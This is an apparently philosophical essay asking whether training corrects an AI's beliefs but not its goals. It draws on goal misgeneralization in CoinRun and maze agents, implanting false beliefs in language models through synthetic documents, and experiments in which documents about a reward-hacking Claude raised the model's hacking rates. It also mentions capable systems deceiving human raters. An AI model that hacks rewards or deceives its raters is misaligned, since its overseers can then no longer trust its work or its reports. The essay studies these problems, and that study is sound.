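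Andy Clark defends the idea of a single state in *Beyond desire?* (2019), arguing that desires emerge from webs of prior "beliefs", some of which bring about actions. According to Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, Clark treats a desire as a prediction of what we would observe if we acted in a certain way. Such predictions differ in weight and in how far ahead they reach. This helps with the mug example, since a brain can register that a hand is at someone's side now and predict that it will be on the mug in a second. Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024), in *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*, also start from the idea that some predictions take priority over others.

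Clark could say that the woman in the clinic predicts that she would feel relief if she took the drug. But she can also predict that she would feel pain if she put her hand on a hot stove, and she may be more confident of that. Clark would still need to explain why she is drawn to the drug and not to the stove. The weight of a prediction can't explain this if it measures her confidence, because the prediction about the stove could then have more weight. If the weight measures something else, such as how strongly the prediction moves her to act, it functions as a desire.

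Junker and colleagues report a further objection from Klein, about how people learn what is worth having. Suppose a man's thirst consists partly in the prediction "when I am thirsty, I drink water". If he could revise this prediction in the ordinary way, several hours of thirst without a drink would be evidence against it, and he might stop expecting to drink instead of looking for water. So the prediction has to resist evidence. But if he finds out that the water is contaminated, he needs to revise it quickly. The prediction could include an exception for contaminated water, but it would also need one for every other situation in which he shouldn't drink. A Humean can explain the case more easily, by saying that the man learns a fact about the water and still wants something safe to drink.

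Junker and colleagues argue that newer versions of predictive processing deal with these problems by giving up the single state. In models the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others introduced in 2015, an agent compares courses of action by their *expected free energy*, which is the sum of *ambiguity* and *risk*. Ambiguity is lower when the agent expects an action to reduce its uncertainty, and risk is lower when the results it expects are closer to the ones it prefers. The models store these preferences separately from what the agent has learned about its surroundings.

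Junker and colleagues imagine an agent that prefers seeing red to seeing blue but has only ever found blue. It learns to expect blue, and its preference for red doesn't change. We can add numbers to their example with the usual formula for risk,

Σ Q(o) ln(Q(o) / C(o)),

where Q(o) is the probability of observing o after a given action and C(o) is the probability that represents the agent's preference. Let C be 0.9 for red and 0.1 for blue. If the agent stays where it is, it is certain to see blue, and the risk is ln(1 / 0.1), or about 2.3. If it opens a door to a room that is equally likely to be red or blue, the risk is ½ ln(0.5 / 0.9) + ½ ln(0.5 / 0.1), or about 0.5. Other things being equal, it will open the door.

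Friston and colleagues describe preferences like the 0.9 for red as prior beliefs. But the agent is certain that it will see blue if it stays, so a 0.9 forecast of seeing red there would contradict that. It can have both numbers because evidence changes what it expects to see, while its preference helps determine where it goes. Junker and colleagues conclude that the preference has all the functional characteristics of a desire. They report that Ryan Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer similarly argued in 2022 that these models contain states with desire's direction of fit.

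In 2021, Sajid and colleagues let evidence change an agent's preferences by the same rule that changes its beliefs. The agent came to prefer whatever it observed most often. In simulations where it met obstacles more often than it reached its goal, it learned to seek out the obstacles. Junker and colleagues compare the agent to someone who stays in an Italian village with one restaurant and orders at random because he can't read the menu. He notices that he has had spaghetti slightly more often than anything else, so he starts to order it more. Eventually he decides that he is someone who enjoys spaghetti, and from then on he expects it every evening and wants nothing else.

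## Does training correct a neural network's beliefs but not its goals?

Sajid and colleagues' agent came to prefer obstacles because its designers had written a rule that updated its preferences from what it observed. Most neural networks have no separate list of preferences for such a rule to update, and engineers shape them through training instead. Yudkowsky claims that training corrects false beliefs but not bad goals in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons why he expects advanced AI to kill everyone.

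Yudkowsky argued that questions about the environment have roughly one set of right answers, and a system with the wrong answers makes predictions that fail. In his words, "reality hits back at your wrong predictions", and training then corrects whatever produced the mistake. Goals have no single right answer of this kind. Several goals may lead to the same behavior in every situation that comes up during training, and so earn the same score. A network could therefore finish training with accurate beliefs and a goal nobody intended, and that goal would show only in situations that training left out.

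He concluded that an AI's *capabilities* (what it can do) will carry over to new situations better than its *alignment* (how well its goals match the ones people intended). Nate Soares made the same claim in *A central AI alignment problem* and called the problem one of the field's most central technical challenges.

Yudkowsky's main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, and it eventually gave humans the intelligence to reach the Moon. But humans also invented contraception, and few of them try to have as many descendants as possible. Steven Byrnes remarks in *Sharp Left Turn discourse* (2025) that if they did, they would bid their life savings for the chance to be a sperm donor. Still, selection shaped human desires well enough to keep people reproducing in the conditions they evolved in. Those desires stopped matching reproductive success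 so closely when the conditions changed. So the example supports the claim that training constrains goals only loosely outside the situations it covers, but not the claim that nothing corrects goals.

### One error for every weight

A neural network is a long calculation containing many adjustable numbers, called *weights*. In training, the network turns an input into an output, and a formula measures the error, or *loss*, by comparing the output with a target. A procedure called gradient descent then calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it.

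Nothing in this procedure marks some weights as beliefs and others as goals. Imagine a network with just two weights, p and u, which scores the action of pulling a lever by multiplying them. Let p be the probability it gives to the lever's delivering juice, and u the value it gives to juice. If p is 0.5 and u is 4, the score is 2. Suppose that the target is 3, so the score is too low by 1. With a learning rate of 0.02, which keeps the steps small, the new weights are

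p = 0.5 + 0.02 × 1 × 4 = 0.58

u = 4 + 0.02 × 1 × 0.5 = 4.01

and the score rises to about 2.33. Both weights changed, each in proportion to its effect on the score. The error didn't reveal whether the network had underrated the chance of juice or the value of juice, and a score of 3 could come from 0.75 × 4 or from 0.5 × 6. Iris's garden party had the same ambiguity.

Now suppose the network also outputs p by itself, and training compares this output with whether juice comes out. The error from this comparison changes p but not u. If the lever delivers juice three times in four, p will settle near 0.75, and the old comparison will then bring u to about 4. But u settles there only because an engineer chose 3 as the target score. If she had chosen 1.5, p would still settle near 0.75, but u would settle near 2.

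Gradient descent can change beliefs and goals equally well, so any difference in how training corrects them must come from what it compares the network's output with. Three common kinds of training compare it with different things.

A language model begins its training by predicting text. It gives a probability to each possible next word, and the loss is usually minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11. The right answer is the word somebody wrote, regardless of what anyone wants the network to do, so the network learns what people tend to write, which isn't always true. If enough people write that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a good predictor will sometimes predict "Sydney".

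A robot might instead have a network that predicts the result of an action, such as where a cup will be after a push. Training compares this prediction with where the cup ends up. A robot built to protect cups and one built to smash them would get the same corrections from the same pushes.

A *reward signal* is a number that rates how well the system did, and training makes highly rated behavior more likely. The number comes from a rule that a designer wrote or from human raters' opinions. If the rule were reversed, the same training process would make the opposite behavior more likely. *AGI Ruin* adds that the number isn't a reliable guide even to what the raters want, since people make systematic errors and a capable system could earn high ratings by deceiving them.

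Reward does correct some goals. If the designer gives points for cups on the shelf, training will change whatever made the robot smash them. Yudkowsky allows for this, since his claim concerns goals that work well in the training cases but badly in a wider range of cases.

### A number that predicts and steers

In *Q-learning*, a standard way of learning from reward, the system keeps a number for each action it can take in each situation. The number is the system's estimate of the total reward that will follow if it takes that action and then the best available ones, with later rewards counting for less.

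Suppose that a cleaning robot's estimate for going through a certain door is 5. It goes through and gets a reward of 1, and in the next room its highest estimate for any action is 2. Rewards one step later count for 0.9 as much, so the trip now looks worth

1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8.

The old estimate was too high by 2.2. With a learning rate of 0.1, the robot moves it a tenth of the way:

5 + 0.1 × (2.8 − 5) = 4.78.

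In some ways the corrected number is like a belief. It can be too high or too low, and it changes when it doesn't match what happened. But it also guides the robot's behavior, because the robot takes whichever action has the highest number. If the estimate for a second door was 4.9, the update switches the robot's preference from the first door to the second. This requires no further desire, only the rule of picking the highest number.

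Hume could still treat this case like the fruit that didn't taste as good as he expected. The robot's attraction to the door weakened because the door led to less than the robot had estimated, so the update corrected something instrumental. *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* (Aronowitz 2024) describes recent work suggesting that people represent both the expected value of actions, which is instrumental, and the intrinsic reward of outcomes. The robot's estimate of 4.78 is an expected value. The reward of 1 was an input to the calculation, and the update didn't change it. If the designer had set the reward to 10, the estimate would have risen to 5.68, and nothing the robot could find in the next room would show that 1 or 10 was the wrong reward.

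The comparison with belief still isn't perfect. The 2 in the calculation was also one of the robot's estimates, so the update partly checked one estimate against another. A bad estimate for the next room could therefore make the estimate for the door worse. It is also generous to say that the robot has beliefs about reward, since it has only a table of numbers and a rule for using them.

A system that learns from reward doesn't have to end up wanting reward. Byrnes points out that he doesn't want to take cocaine, so any theory of reinforcement learning that predicts he does is wrong. A system may instead come to pursue something that happened to accompany reward during its training.

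### The coin at the end of the level

An experiment with a simple video game shows how this can happen. In CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. It earns 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. Then they moved the coin to random places that the agent could reach.

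The agent still handled the obstacles well, but it usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. It collected the coin slightly more often than an agent that couldn't see the coin would have by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a similar agent that got stuck jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. On the training levels, "get the coin" and "go right" had been the same task, because any run that achieved one achieved the other.

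Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. Perhaps, though, the agent still wanted the coin and believed it was at the far end. The coin was on the screen when the agent passed it, which counts against this reading, although Langosco and colleagues note that an agent might not recognise a coin in an unfamiliar place. Or perhaps the agent just had a habit of moving right, without any goal or belief.

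Their formal definition is meant to deal with the last possibility. Roughly, an agent has a goal if assuming that it maximizes some reward predicts its behavior better than assuming that it is a mechanism with no goal. However, this doesn't separate goals from beliefs, because "it wants to reach the far end" and "it wants the coin and thinks the coin is at the far end" predict the same behavior.

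The answer may also depend on which part of the network we ask about. In this agent, the *actor* chooses actions and the *critic* estimates future reward. Langosco and colleagues found that the two had learned different substitutes for the coin. The actor had learned to go in a direction, and the critic had learned to value a location. If the critic's estimate is anything like a belief, it was false once the coin had moved, but the actor wasn't simply heading for the place the critic rated highly.

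In another of their games, the agent earned rewards only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys. When Langosco and colleagues reversed the proportions, the agent routinely gathered all the keys before it opened the remaining chests. Unlike Maria, who gave up on the closed shop, it kept collecting keys it couldn't use. Collecting keys seems to have changed from a means into an end, though an agent that still took keys to be scarce would behave the same way.

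Suppose two agents keep learning after training, but only by predicting what they will see. One wants the coin and the other wants to reach the far end of the level, and both expect the coin to be at the far end. On the new levels, both see the coin somewhere else, and their failed predictions lead them to correct their beliefs about where it is. The first agent changes its route, while the second keeps running to the far end without expecting to find a coin there. Neither agent's goal has changed. The second agent also has no reason to want the first one's goal, because accurate information helps each of them get what it already wants, as with Nadia and Omar in Good's theorem.

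The designers could also determine the goal by bringing back the reward. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agents became much better at going for it. Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that scattering coins over the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to collect them anywhere. Training can therefore correct a goal, and in this game it took very little data. But it worked because the designers had decided that the coin mattered. If they had rewarded reaching the wall, the same levels would have taught the agents to ignore the coin.

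Past data leave beliefs about new situations open, just as they leave goals open. Before the coin moved, "the coin is always at the far right" fitted the evidence perfectly, and nothing in the training levels could have shown that it was false. So Yudkowsky's asymmetry between beliefs and goals can't simply be that past data leave goals open. The two differ in where the next correction can come from. Any new level can correct a belief about coins, whether or not anyone is watching, but it corrects the goal only if somebody attaches a reward to the level.

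Sometimes even the designers' reward doesn't show exactly what they wanted. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. They call this a failure only if the agent was meant to collect lines rather than yellow things. But an agent that expected a line where there was a gem would be wrong whatever its designers had meant.

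### What a capable agent has to know

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a stronger result about beliefs. It applies to agents that can take on many different goals in an environment with a finite number of states, where every state can be reached from every other and the agent can see which state it is in. A goal might be to reach one state, then a second, and so on. The goal's *depth*, n, is the number of steps in its longest sequence. The agent's chance of achieving any goal up to that depth must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, so δ limits how far the agent can fall short.

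Richens and colleagues showed how to work out, from such an agent's choices alone, the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The error in the answer is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If an action has its effect half the time and the agent performs as well as possible, the error in its model can't exceed 0.1 for goals of depth 51, or 0.05 for goals of depth 201. If the agent is only half as successful as the best possible one, the goals must have a depth of 101 to guarantee an error of at most 0.1. So even an agent that often fails must contain an accurate model if it does reasonably well on long enough tasks.

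The method is to offer the agent a choice between two incompatible tasks and see which it attempts. Suppose we ask a robot to push a sticky door ten times, and to choose beforehand whether to get it open at most six times or more than six times. A competent robot will choose whichever is more likely. If we repeat the offer with five, seven and other numbers in place of six, we can estimate how often the door opens from the number at which the robot's choice switches.

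The proof doesn't cover agents that only need to achieve immediate results. Richens and colleagues constructed one whose choices are the best possible whatever the probabilities are, so its choices reveal nothing about the environment. They also tested their method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the proof's assumptions, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to partially visible environments and less general agents.

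Richens and colleagues say that the agent's choices encode the model, but that they haven't shown that the agent plans with it or what the agent knows in any deeper sense. Their theorem also doesn't explain how a wrong model gets corrected. It implies that an agent can't be competent without an accurate model, so the correction it supports is closest to selection, in which engineers discard the agents that fail.

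The theorem doesn't constrain goals in the same way. Its agents receive their goals from outside, and an agent can use the same model of the world to pursue whichever goal it is given. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, researchers instead try to infer an agent's goal from its behavior and a model of its environment. Richens and colleagues note that this fully determines the goal only if we know how the agent would best behave in several environments, which agrees with what happened when the coin moved. But identifying an agent's goal doesn't show that it had to have that goal.

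A comparable theorem about goals would need a right goal for the agent's goal to approximate, as its world model approximates the real probabilities. The right goal could be the one the designers intended. An agent that did nearly as well as possible by their standard in every environment would have to act nearly as if it shared their goal. That is close to a truism, though, and designers can't test every environment. For the world model, success at a fairly small set of simple tasks is enough. The 2 per cent result suggests that a small set of well-chosen levels may sometimes be enough for a goal too, at least in a game with one coin.

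### Knowing what people value

Beren Millidge thinks Yudkowsky has the comparison backwards. In *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024), he argues that judging outcomes is easier than bringing them about, just as checking a proof is easier than finding one. Small children know what they want long before they can get it. Engineers often train language models with a *reward model*, which predicts how people would rate an answer and is usually a small addition to a much larger network. Millidge takes this as evidence that a network that understands the world can easily learn to judge outcomes. He also argues that a system uncertain whether something is good can cautiously assume it is bad, whereas uncertainty about how to get something done is harder to handle.

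Byrnes notes that he doesn't know how to make a deadly virus, but he already knows he is against making one. If people can pass on preferences like this to an AI, it could learn to reject some dangerous actions before it was able to perform them.

Millidge also says that human values are fairly simple to compute and that networks learn them with almost no extra training, because people write about them so much. Yudkowsky thinks that training finds what makes minds work well in general because it has a simple structure, and that alignment has no simple core for training to find. They may be talking about different things. Training corrects a network whenever it mispredicts what people write about right and wrong, so the network may well come to represent human values accurately. But that would be a belief about what people value. A confidence trickster needs accurate beliefs about what his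 victims want, but he doesn't share their goals.

*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* similarly argues that the main obstacle isn't AIs being confused about what their supervisors want them to want. Millidge's argument therefore also has to show that a system that judges well will pursue what it judges to be good. He thinks this is easy to achieve in a system that plans explicitly, since engineers can give the planner whatever standard they like. But he admits that he doesn't fully understand how to instil values in the parts of a system that act without planning, and that a system trained directly against a reward model may find answers that the model mistakenly rates highly.

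Byrnes's answer depends on how much people stay involved. He is happy with how people use language models now, because users can check each new idea and give feedback on it. He worries about systems that come up with ideas, judge them and build on them without people, since these would keep discovering options that nobody had given feedback on. He thinks such a system might keep its good motives, but that we can't assume it will, and on the whole he leans towards pessimism. That seems fair, since agents that run past coins show that the failure can happen but not how often it will happen in a system that has read a great deal about what people care about.

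### Reward as evidence

John Wentworth and David Lorell propose a way a mind could learn about its goals from reward. People say things like "I thought I wanted to be a lawyer, but I was wrong," as if they had beliefs about their own values and could learn that those beliefs were false. According to *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, the sequel to their 2024 proposal, the brain treats its reward signals as evidence about what the person values.

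Suppose that Ravi thinks there is an even chance that sea swimming is something he values. He expects to enjoy his first swim with probability 0.8 if it is and 0.4 if it isn't. If he enjoys it, the probability that he values sea swimming rises to

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 2/3.

Then he remembers that it was the first sunny day for weeks, and that he would have enjoyed almost anything outdoors. If the chance of enjoying the swim was 0.9 either way, the enjoyment is no evidence, and the probability goes back to 1/2. A Q-learning update has no such step, so it would have raised the estimate for swimming and left it there until another swim lowered it. So if people discount their pleasures in this way, they are doing something more like reasoning than habit formation.

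*Reward is the evidence from which we learn about our values* describes a sadist who feels good whenever he hurts somebody but doesn't endorse hurting people and avoids it. Wentworth and Lorell could say that he attributes the pleasure to a quirk of his brain, as Ravi attributes his to the sun. But then he needs a reason to discount this pleasure and trust the pleasure he takes in helping people, and the reward signals alone don't provide one.

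It is also unclear what Ravi's beliefs about his values describe. Wentworth and Lorell compare values to Harry Potter, whom people can learn about and get wrong even though he doesn't exist. Just as people learn about him only from books and films, they learn about their values from reward signals. On this view, the singer who found that fame meant nothing to her learned that she had been wrong about what she valued. But someone whose brain had responded to fame with delight would have learned the opposite and been just as right. A Humean can accept all this, since both singers learned something about themselves, not whether fame is worth wanting.

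An AI could treat reward as evidence in the same way, though about its designers' values instead of its own. After the original CoinRun training, such an agent might think it equally likely that its designers wanted it to get the coin and that they wanted it to reach the far end. It could learn which they wanted from a message saying "we meant the coin", with no further reward. But the message would change the agent's behavior only if the agent already wanted to do what its designers intended. Training would have had to give it that goal, even though an agent that only wanted to run to the right would have earned exactly the same rewards.

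## Do neural networks represent what is true apart from what they pursue?

Agents with different goals can earn the same reward in training, so an engineer who wants to know which goal her agent has might look inside the network. This would be easier if the network stored facts and goals in separate places.

A car's navigation device represents what is true separately from what it pursues, because it stores both a map and a destination. If the driver marks a bridge as closed, the device picks a different route but still guides her to her sister's house. If she then enters a new destination, the route changes again, but the device still shows the bridge as closed. Since both edits change the route, we can only tell which kind someone has made by also checking where the car ends up and whether the device shows the bridge as closed.

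The device's designers know which part is the map, but nobody labels the parts of a trained network. Researchers therefore change the network's internal numbers and see which of the two patterns results.

### Where the cheese is

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When the cheese could be anywhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, much like the agent in CoinRun. In about 5,000 mazes where the network had to choose between them, Mini and colleagues could partly predict its choice from the straight-line distance to the cheese, ignoring walls, even after they accounted for the number of steps needed to get there. If the network simply wanted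 cheese and planned its route, the straight-line distance would not affect its choice once the number of steps was accounted for.

About halfway through its calculation, the network produces 128 grids of numbers, called *activations*, which change with every maze, while the weights stay fixed after training. In 11 of the grids, the high numbers tracked the cheese's position. Mini and colleagues replaced these 11 grids with ones from another maze. At the square where the network had to choose, its most likely move changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes if the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11 per cent if it was in the same place. Raising just one of the 32,768 numbers in the 128 grids often sent the network to the matching part of the maze and away from the real cheese.

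So one number seems to mean both "the cheese is there" and "go there". Mini and colleagues describe the 11 grids as representing a goal, but a false belief about where the cheese is would have the same effect as a new goal. If someone tells a hungry man that the cheese is in the cellar, he will go there without any change in what he wants. Some details fit this reading well. When the substituted grids came from a maze where the cheese was far from the top-right corner, the network ignored the supposed cheese and went to the corner, as it sometimes did with real cheese. The edit seems to have changed where the network took the cheese to be without changing its inclinations toward the cheese and the corner.

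But people can use a belief about cheese for many purposes, and this network can only make moves. The experiment doesn't show that it could use the cheese's location for anything except approaching it, which makes the grids similar to the hen's food call as Millikan describes it. Retraining only the later part of the network to avoid cheese would be one way to test this. If the grids still marked the cheese and the network used them to keep away, that would show that the grids can represent the cheese's location without directing the network toward it. The grids are also only part of the mechanism, since moving the real cheese redirected the network more reliably than any of the edits.

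*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) describes a network that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves alone, with no description of the board or the rules. Researchers then trained a *probe*, a small separate program for reading a particular fact from a network's activations. The probe could identify whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent.

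A probe can pick up information that the network never uses. To rule this out, researchers edit the activations that represent a square and check whether the network's moves change to suit the altered board. The state of one square matters to many moves, so a representation of it works like part of a map. But this network learned to continue games with legal moves, not to win them, so it had hardly any goal.

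### Wanting to refuse and expecting to refuse

Language models can answer questions as well as act, which should make it easier to tell their facts from their goals. But a chat model's refusals can be described as either desires or expectations. The model starts out as a predictor of text, and further training makes it reply as an assistant that refuses certain requests. We can say that the model wants the assistant not to discuss methods of suicide, or that it is almost certain the assistant never discusses them and writes what it expects the assistant to write.

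In an ordinary conversation, a model would refuse a forbidden request whether it expected the assistant to refuse or had a desire to refuse. To separate the two, someone could insert the beginning of a forbidden answer into the conversation, as if the assistant had already written it. This is evidence against the expectation. If the expectation weakens in response, as beliefs usually do, the model will continue the answer. A desire should persist and lead the model to break off. But a model might also expect an assistant that had slipped to notice and apologise, so breaking off wouldn't prove that the model had a desire, though continuing would suggest that it had no strong one.

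Another test would use an assistant that someone has tampered with. Suppose the model reads a log of this assistant's conversations and confidently forecasts that the assistant will answer the next forbidden question, yet refuses to answer the same question itself. A general expectation about assistants couldn't explain that refusal. A defender of the expectation reading could reply that the model expects different things of two characters, the tampered assistant and the one it plays itself. That may be true, but the first expectation only forecasts what a character will write, while the second makes the model write it. Even if we call both of them expectations, they differ in the way beliefs and desires were supposed to differ.

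The two readings therefore predict different things only if we can establish what the model expects without inferring it from the refusal. A more direct approach is to change what a model has read about assistants and see whether its behavior changes too. We first look at what happens when researchers change a model's beliefs about something else.

### Cakes at 450 degrees

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to make language models believe 24 false claims, including that cakes usually bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each claim, a language model wrote 40,000 documents that treated it as true, including news articles and textbook passages. Slocum and colleagues mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained a model with 70 billion weights to predict the text. For comparison, they gave a copy without this training a persuasive prompt asserting the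 claim. They also tried editing particular weights directly, which worked badly.

The model that had read the documents repeated the false temperature and also used it when writing code for a smart oven and answering questions about safety in commercial bakeries. It was apparently still trying to do what the user asked, and the false fact changed how it did so. However, these tests were about facts, and a full test of whether the model represents facts separately from its aims would also have to check that its aims had stayed the same.

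Models that had only seen the prompt also did well on these tasks, but they often abandoned the claim when a second model argued against it for four turns. The models trained on documents mostly kept it and argued back. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes an intermediate method. It trains a model on documents, each paired with a statement of the fact that the document assumes, so that a prompt can later supply the fact. This worked better than ordinary prompting, but the models still gave up the belief under repeated push-back.

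Slocum and colleagues count resistance to challenge as a sign of real belief. On Michael Smith's definition, it would instead be a sign of desire, since beliefs tend to give way and desires tend to last. Grace Helton, as Goldstein and Levinstein report, has argued that a person believes something only if they are able to change their mind in response to strong evidence against it. These standards can be reconciled if a belief should resist weak evidence but yield to strong evidence. A baker who has read thousands of documents recommending 450°F shouldn't change her mind because one stranger disagrees. But if she watched cake after cake burn and still didn't reconsider, we might wonder whether her state was a belief. A good test would therefore vary the strength of the evidence and check whether the model's resistance fell as the evidence grew stronger.

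The prompted models seem to have supposed the claim was true for the sake of the task. Slocum and colleagues trained a probe on the models' internal representations of ordinary true and false statements, then applied it to the implanted claims. Except with the most absurd claims, the probe usually classified the false claim as true and the fact it replaced as false, both in the prompted models and in those trained on documents. So the probe seems to detect whether a model is treating something as true at the moment, which a model does when it assumes or pretends as well as when it believes.

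In a harder test, Slocum and colleagues gave a smaller model 20 false claims and 20 true ones in the same way. They trained probes to separate true from false on every topic but one, then tested them on that one. The probes detected most of the implanted falsehoods and missed only the most plausible, such as invented details of recent news. Some of the features the probes relied on respond to hypothetical scenarios, so the model may have stored the less plausible claims somewhat as a person stores the plot of a novel. The researchers warn that a detectable difference doesn't prove that the model disbelieves the claims, because a probe can also pick up quirks of the artificial documents.

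Edits to what a model represents as true can be imprecise. *What happens when you train models on false facts* reports that a model with 3 billion weights changed related beliefs in the expected direction but also changed unrelated ones. A model with 8 billion weights usually left unrelated beliefs alone but didn't always adjust the related ones. One of Slocum and colleagues' models used a false law of gravity to solve physics problems, then correctly called the law false when they asked it to criticise a text. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your* concludes that language models have "belief-like behavioral tendencies" rather than crisp beliefs. That seems right for the gravity case, though some people also believe one thing in an exam and another in the kitchen.

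### Documents about how AI behaves

A model that has read about cakes can use what it learned in any baking task. Reading about AI assistants could affect it differently, because it will write as an assistant itself.

Hu, Wright and colleagues tested this in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, using two sets of documents. *Reward hacking* means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. One set described a fictional world in which Claude, Anthropic's AI model, often does this, and the other described a world in which Claude never does. Neither set contained examples of reward hacking for the model to copy, and both used the relevant vocabulary about equally often.

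Before this training, the largest model in the main series hacked in 4.7 per cent of test responses. The rate rose to 9.1 per cent after training on descriptions of a Claude that hacks, and fell to 3.5 per cent after training on descriptions of a Claude that doesn't. For Haiku, a separate model, the rate went from 4.1 per cent to 7.2 and 2.9 per cent respectively. Two of the smaller models didn't fit the pattern, and Hu and colleagues call the work preliminary. Still, the descriptions appear to have changed the models' behaviour without any reward or demonstration.

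A Humean might say that the model always aimed to write what Claude would write, and that the documents changed only its belief about what that was. The case would then be like Hume's example of the fruit. But this desire is hard to find in the model. The navigation device stores its destination as an entry that the driver can change. A model trained to predict text need not contain an entry for "write what Claude would write", because producing the likely next word is how it works.

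The model's written reasoning complicates this explanation. Before the training, the largest model reasoned about earning reward in 0.5 per cent of responses. Training on documents about a hacking Claude raised this to 7.3 per cent, and training on documents about an honest Claude raised it to 2.2 per cent. Hu and colleagues think the second increase happened because some of the documents about an honest Claude presented honest work as the best way to earn reward. The model trained on those documents reasoned more about reward but hacked less, so it seems to have picked up both a goal and a belief about how to achieve it from the same descriptions.

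In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment of this kind. They trained four models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch and varied only the text about AI. For two of the models, they added millions of artificial documents, about 1 per cent of the training text, in which AI systems behaved either badly or well in high-stakes situations. They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and had it choose between a good and a bad action in 4,174 scenarios. The added documents covered about two-thirds of these scenarios. The table shows how often the models chose the bad action.

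| Text about AI | Scenarios the documents covered | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra text about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra text about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The fall to 9 per cent is striking, but these models had only learned to predict text. As Tice and colleagues say, the test measures how the model predicts an "AI assistant" will behave. A model that has read thousands of stories about well-behaved assistants should predict good behavior, as a person would. So far, the result is about belief, and whether it is also about aims depends on how the model behaves when it acts as an assistant.

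Tice and colleagues then trained all four models in the same way to follow instructions and prefer better answers, and added a prompt telling them to be helpful, harmless and honest. The model trained earlier on ordinary web text now chose the bad action 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the model whose early training included text about good AI. The early training text still made a large difference, although the test remained a choice between two written options.

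More surprisingly, after the same further training, the model that had read extra text about AI behaving badly chose bad actions less often than the model with ordinary web text. Tice and colleagues suggest that familiarity with the behavior may have made it easier to train away. If so, a model can learn a lot about how AI systems misbehave and then misbehave less. Hu and colleagues similarly found that realistic further training removed most of the effect of their documents, including almost all of the most harmful behavior. It would help to ask such models afterwards how Claude usually behaves. If they still described Claude as a reward hacker but no longer hacked rewards themselves, the training would have changed their behavior without changing their description of Claude.

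Descriptions can also affect what models learn from later training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a *Model Spec*, a statement of how a developer wants its model to behave. The models then went through identical training on good behavior, but ended up with different values depending on which Model Spec the documents discussed. Before the models received any rewards or examples, the documents seem to have helped settle the kind of question that CoinRun's training levels left open.

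If a model writes what it expects an assistant to write, its expectations about itself also escape the correction that Yudkowsky relied on. A model that expects assistants to cheat will cheat, and one that expects them to be honest will be honest. Both predictions come true, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer one over the other. In practice, the effect is only partial. Hu and colleagues' documents described a Claude that hacks frequently, but the largest model trained on them hacked in about one test in eleven. If that model expected to hack most of the time, it was wrong, and a record of its behavior could have corrected it.

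### Which would you prefer?

Other researchers have started with desire. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They asked each question several times in both orders, since a model may favour whichever option comes first. A model that always picked the first option would count as indifferent between the two.

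They then fitted the choices to a formula that gives each outcome an average value μ and a spread σ:

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ turns the result into a probability using the normal curve. If x has an average value of 1 and y of 0, and σ² is 0.5 for both, the result is Φ(1), so the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time. If the formula fits a model's choices well, they reflect a fairly stable ranking.

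The larger models were more consistent. One check was to look for cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. If a model answered at random, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a cycle. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent did. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that these models have value systems and aren't just parroting opinions.

The results show that the answers have an order, but beliefs have one too. If someone asked a model to compare the heights of 500 mountains, two at a time, its answers would contain few cycles, but this wouldn't show that it wanted mountains to be tall. A model that had learned how an assistant would rank the outcomes could give equally consistent answers without caring about any of them. The rankings also mix belief with desire, as Iris's preferences did. A model might rank property rights for AIs highly because it expects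 them to bring prosperity, not because it values the rights themselves.

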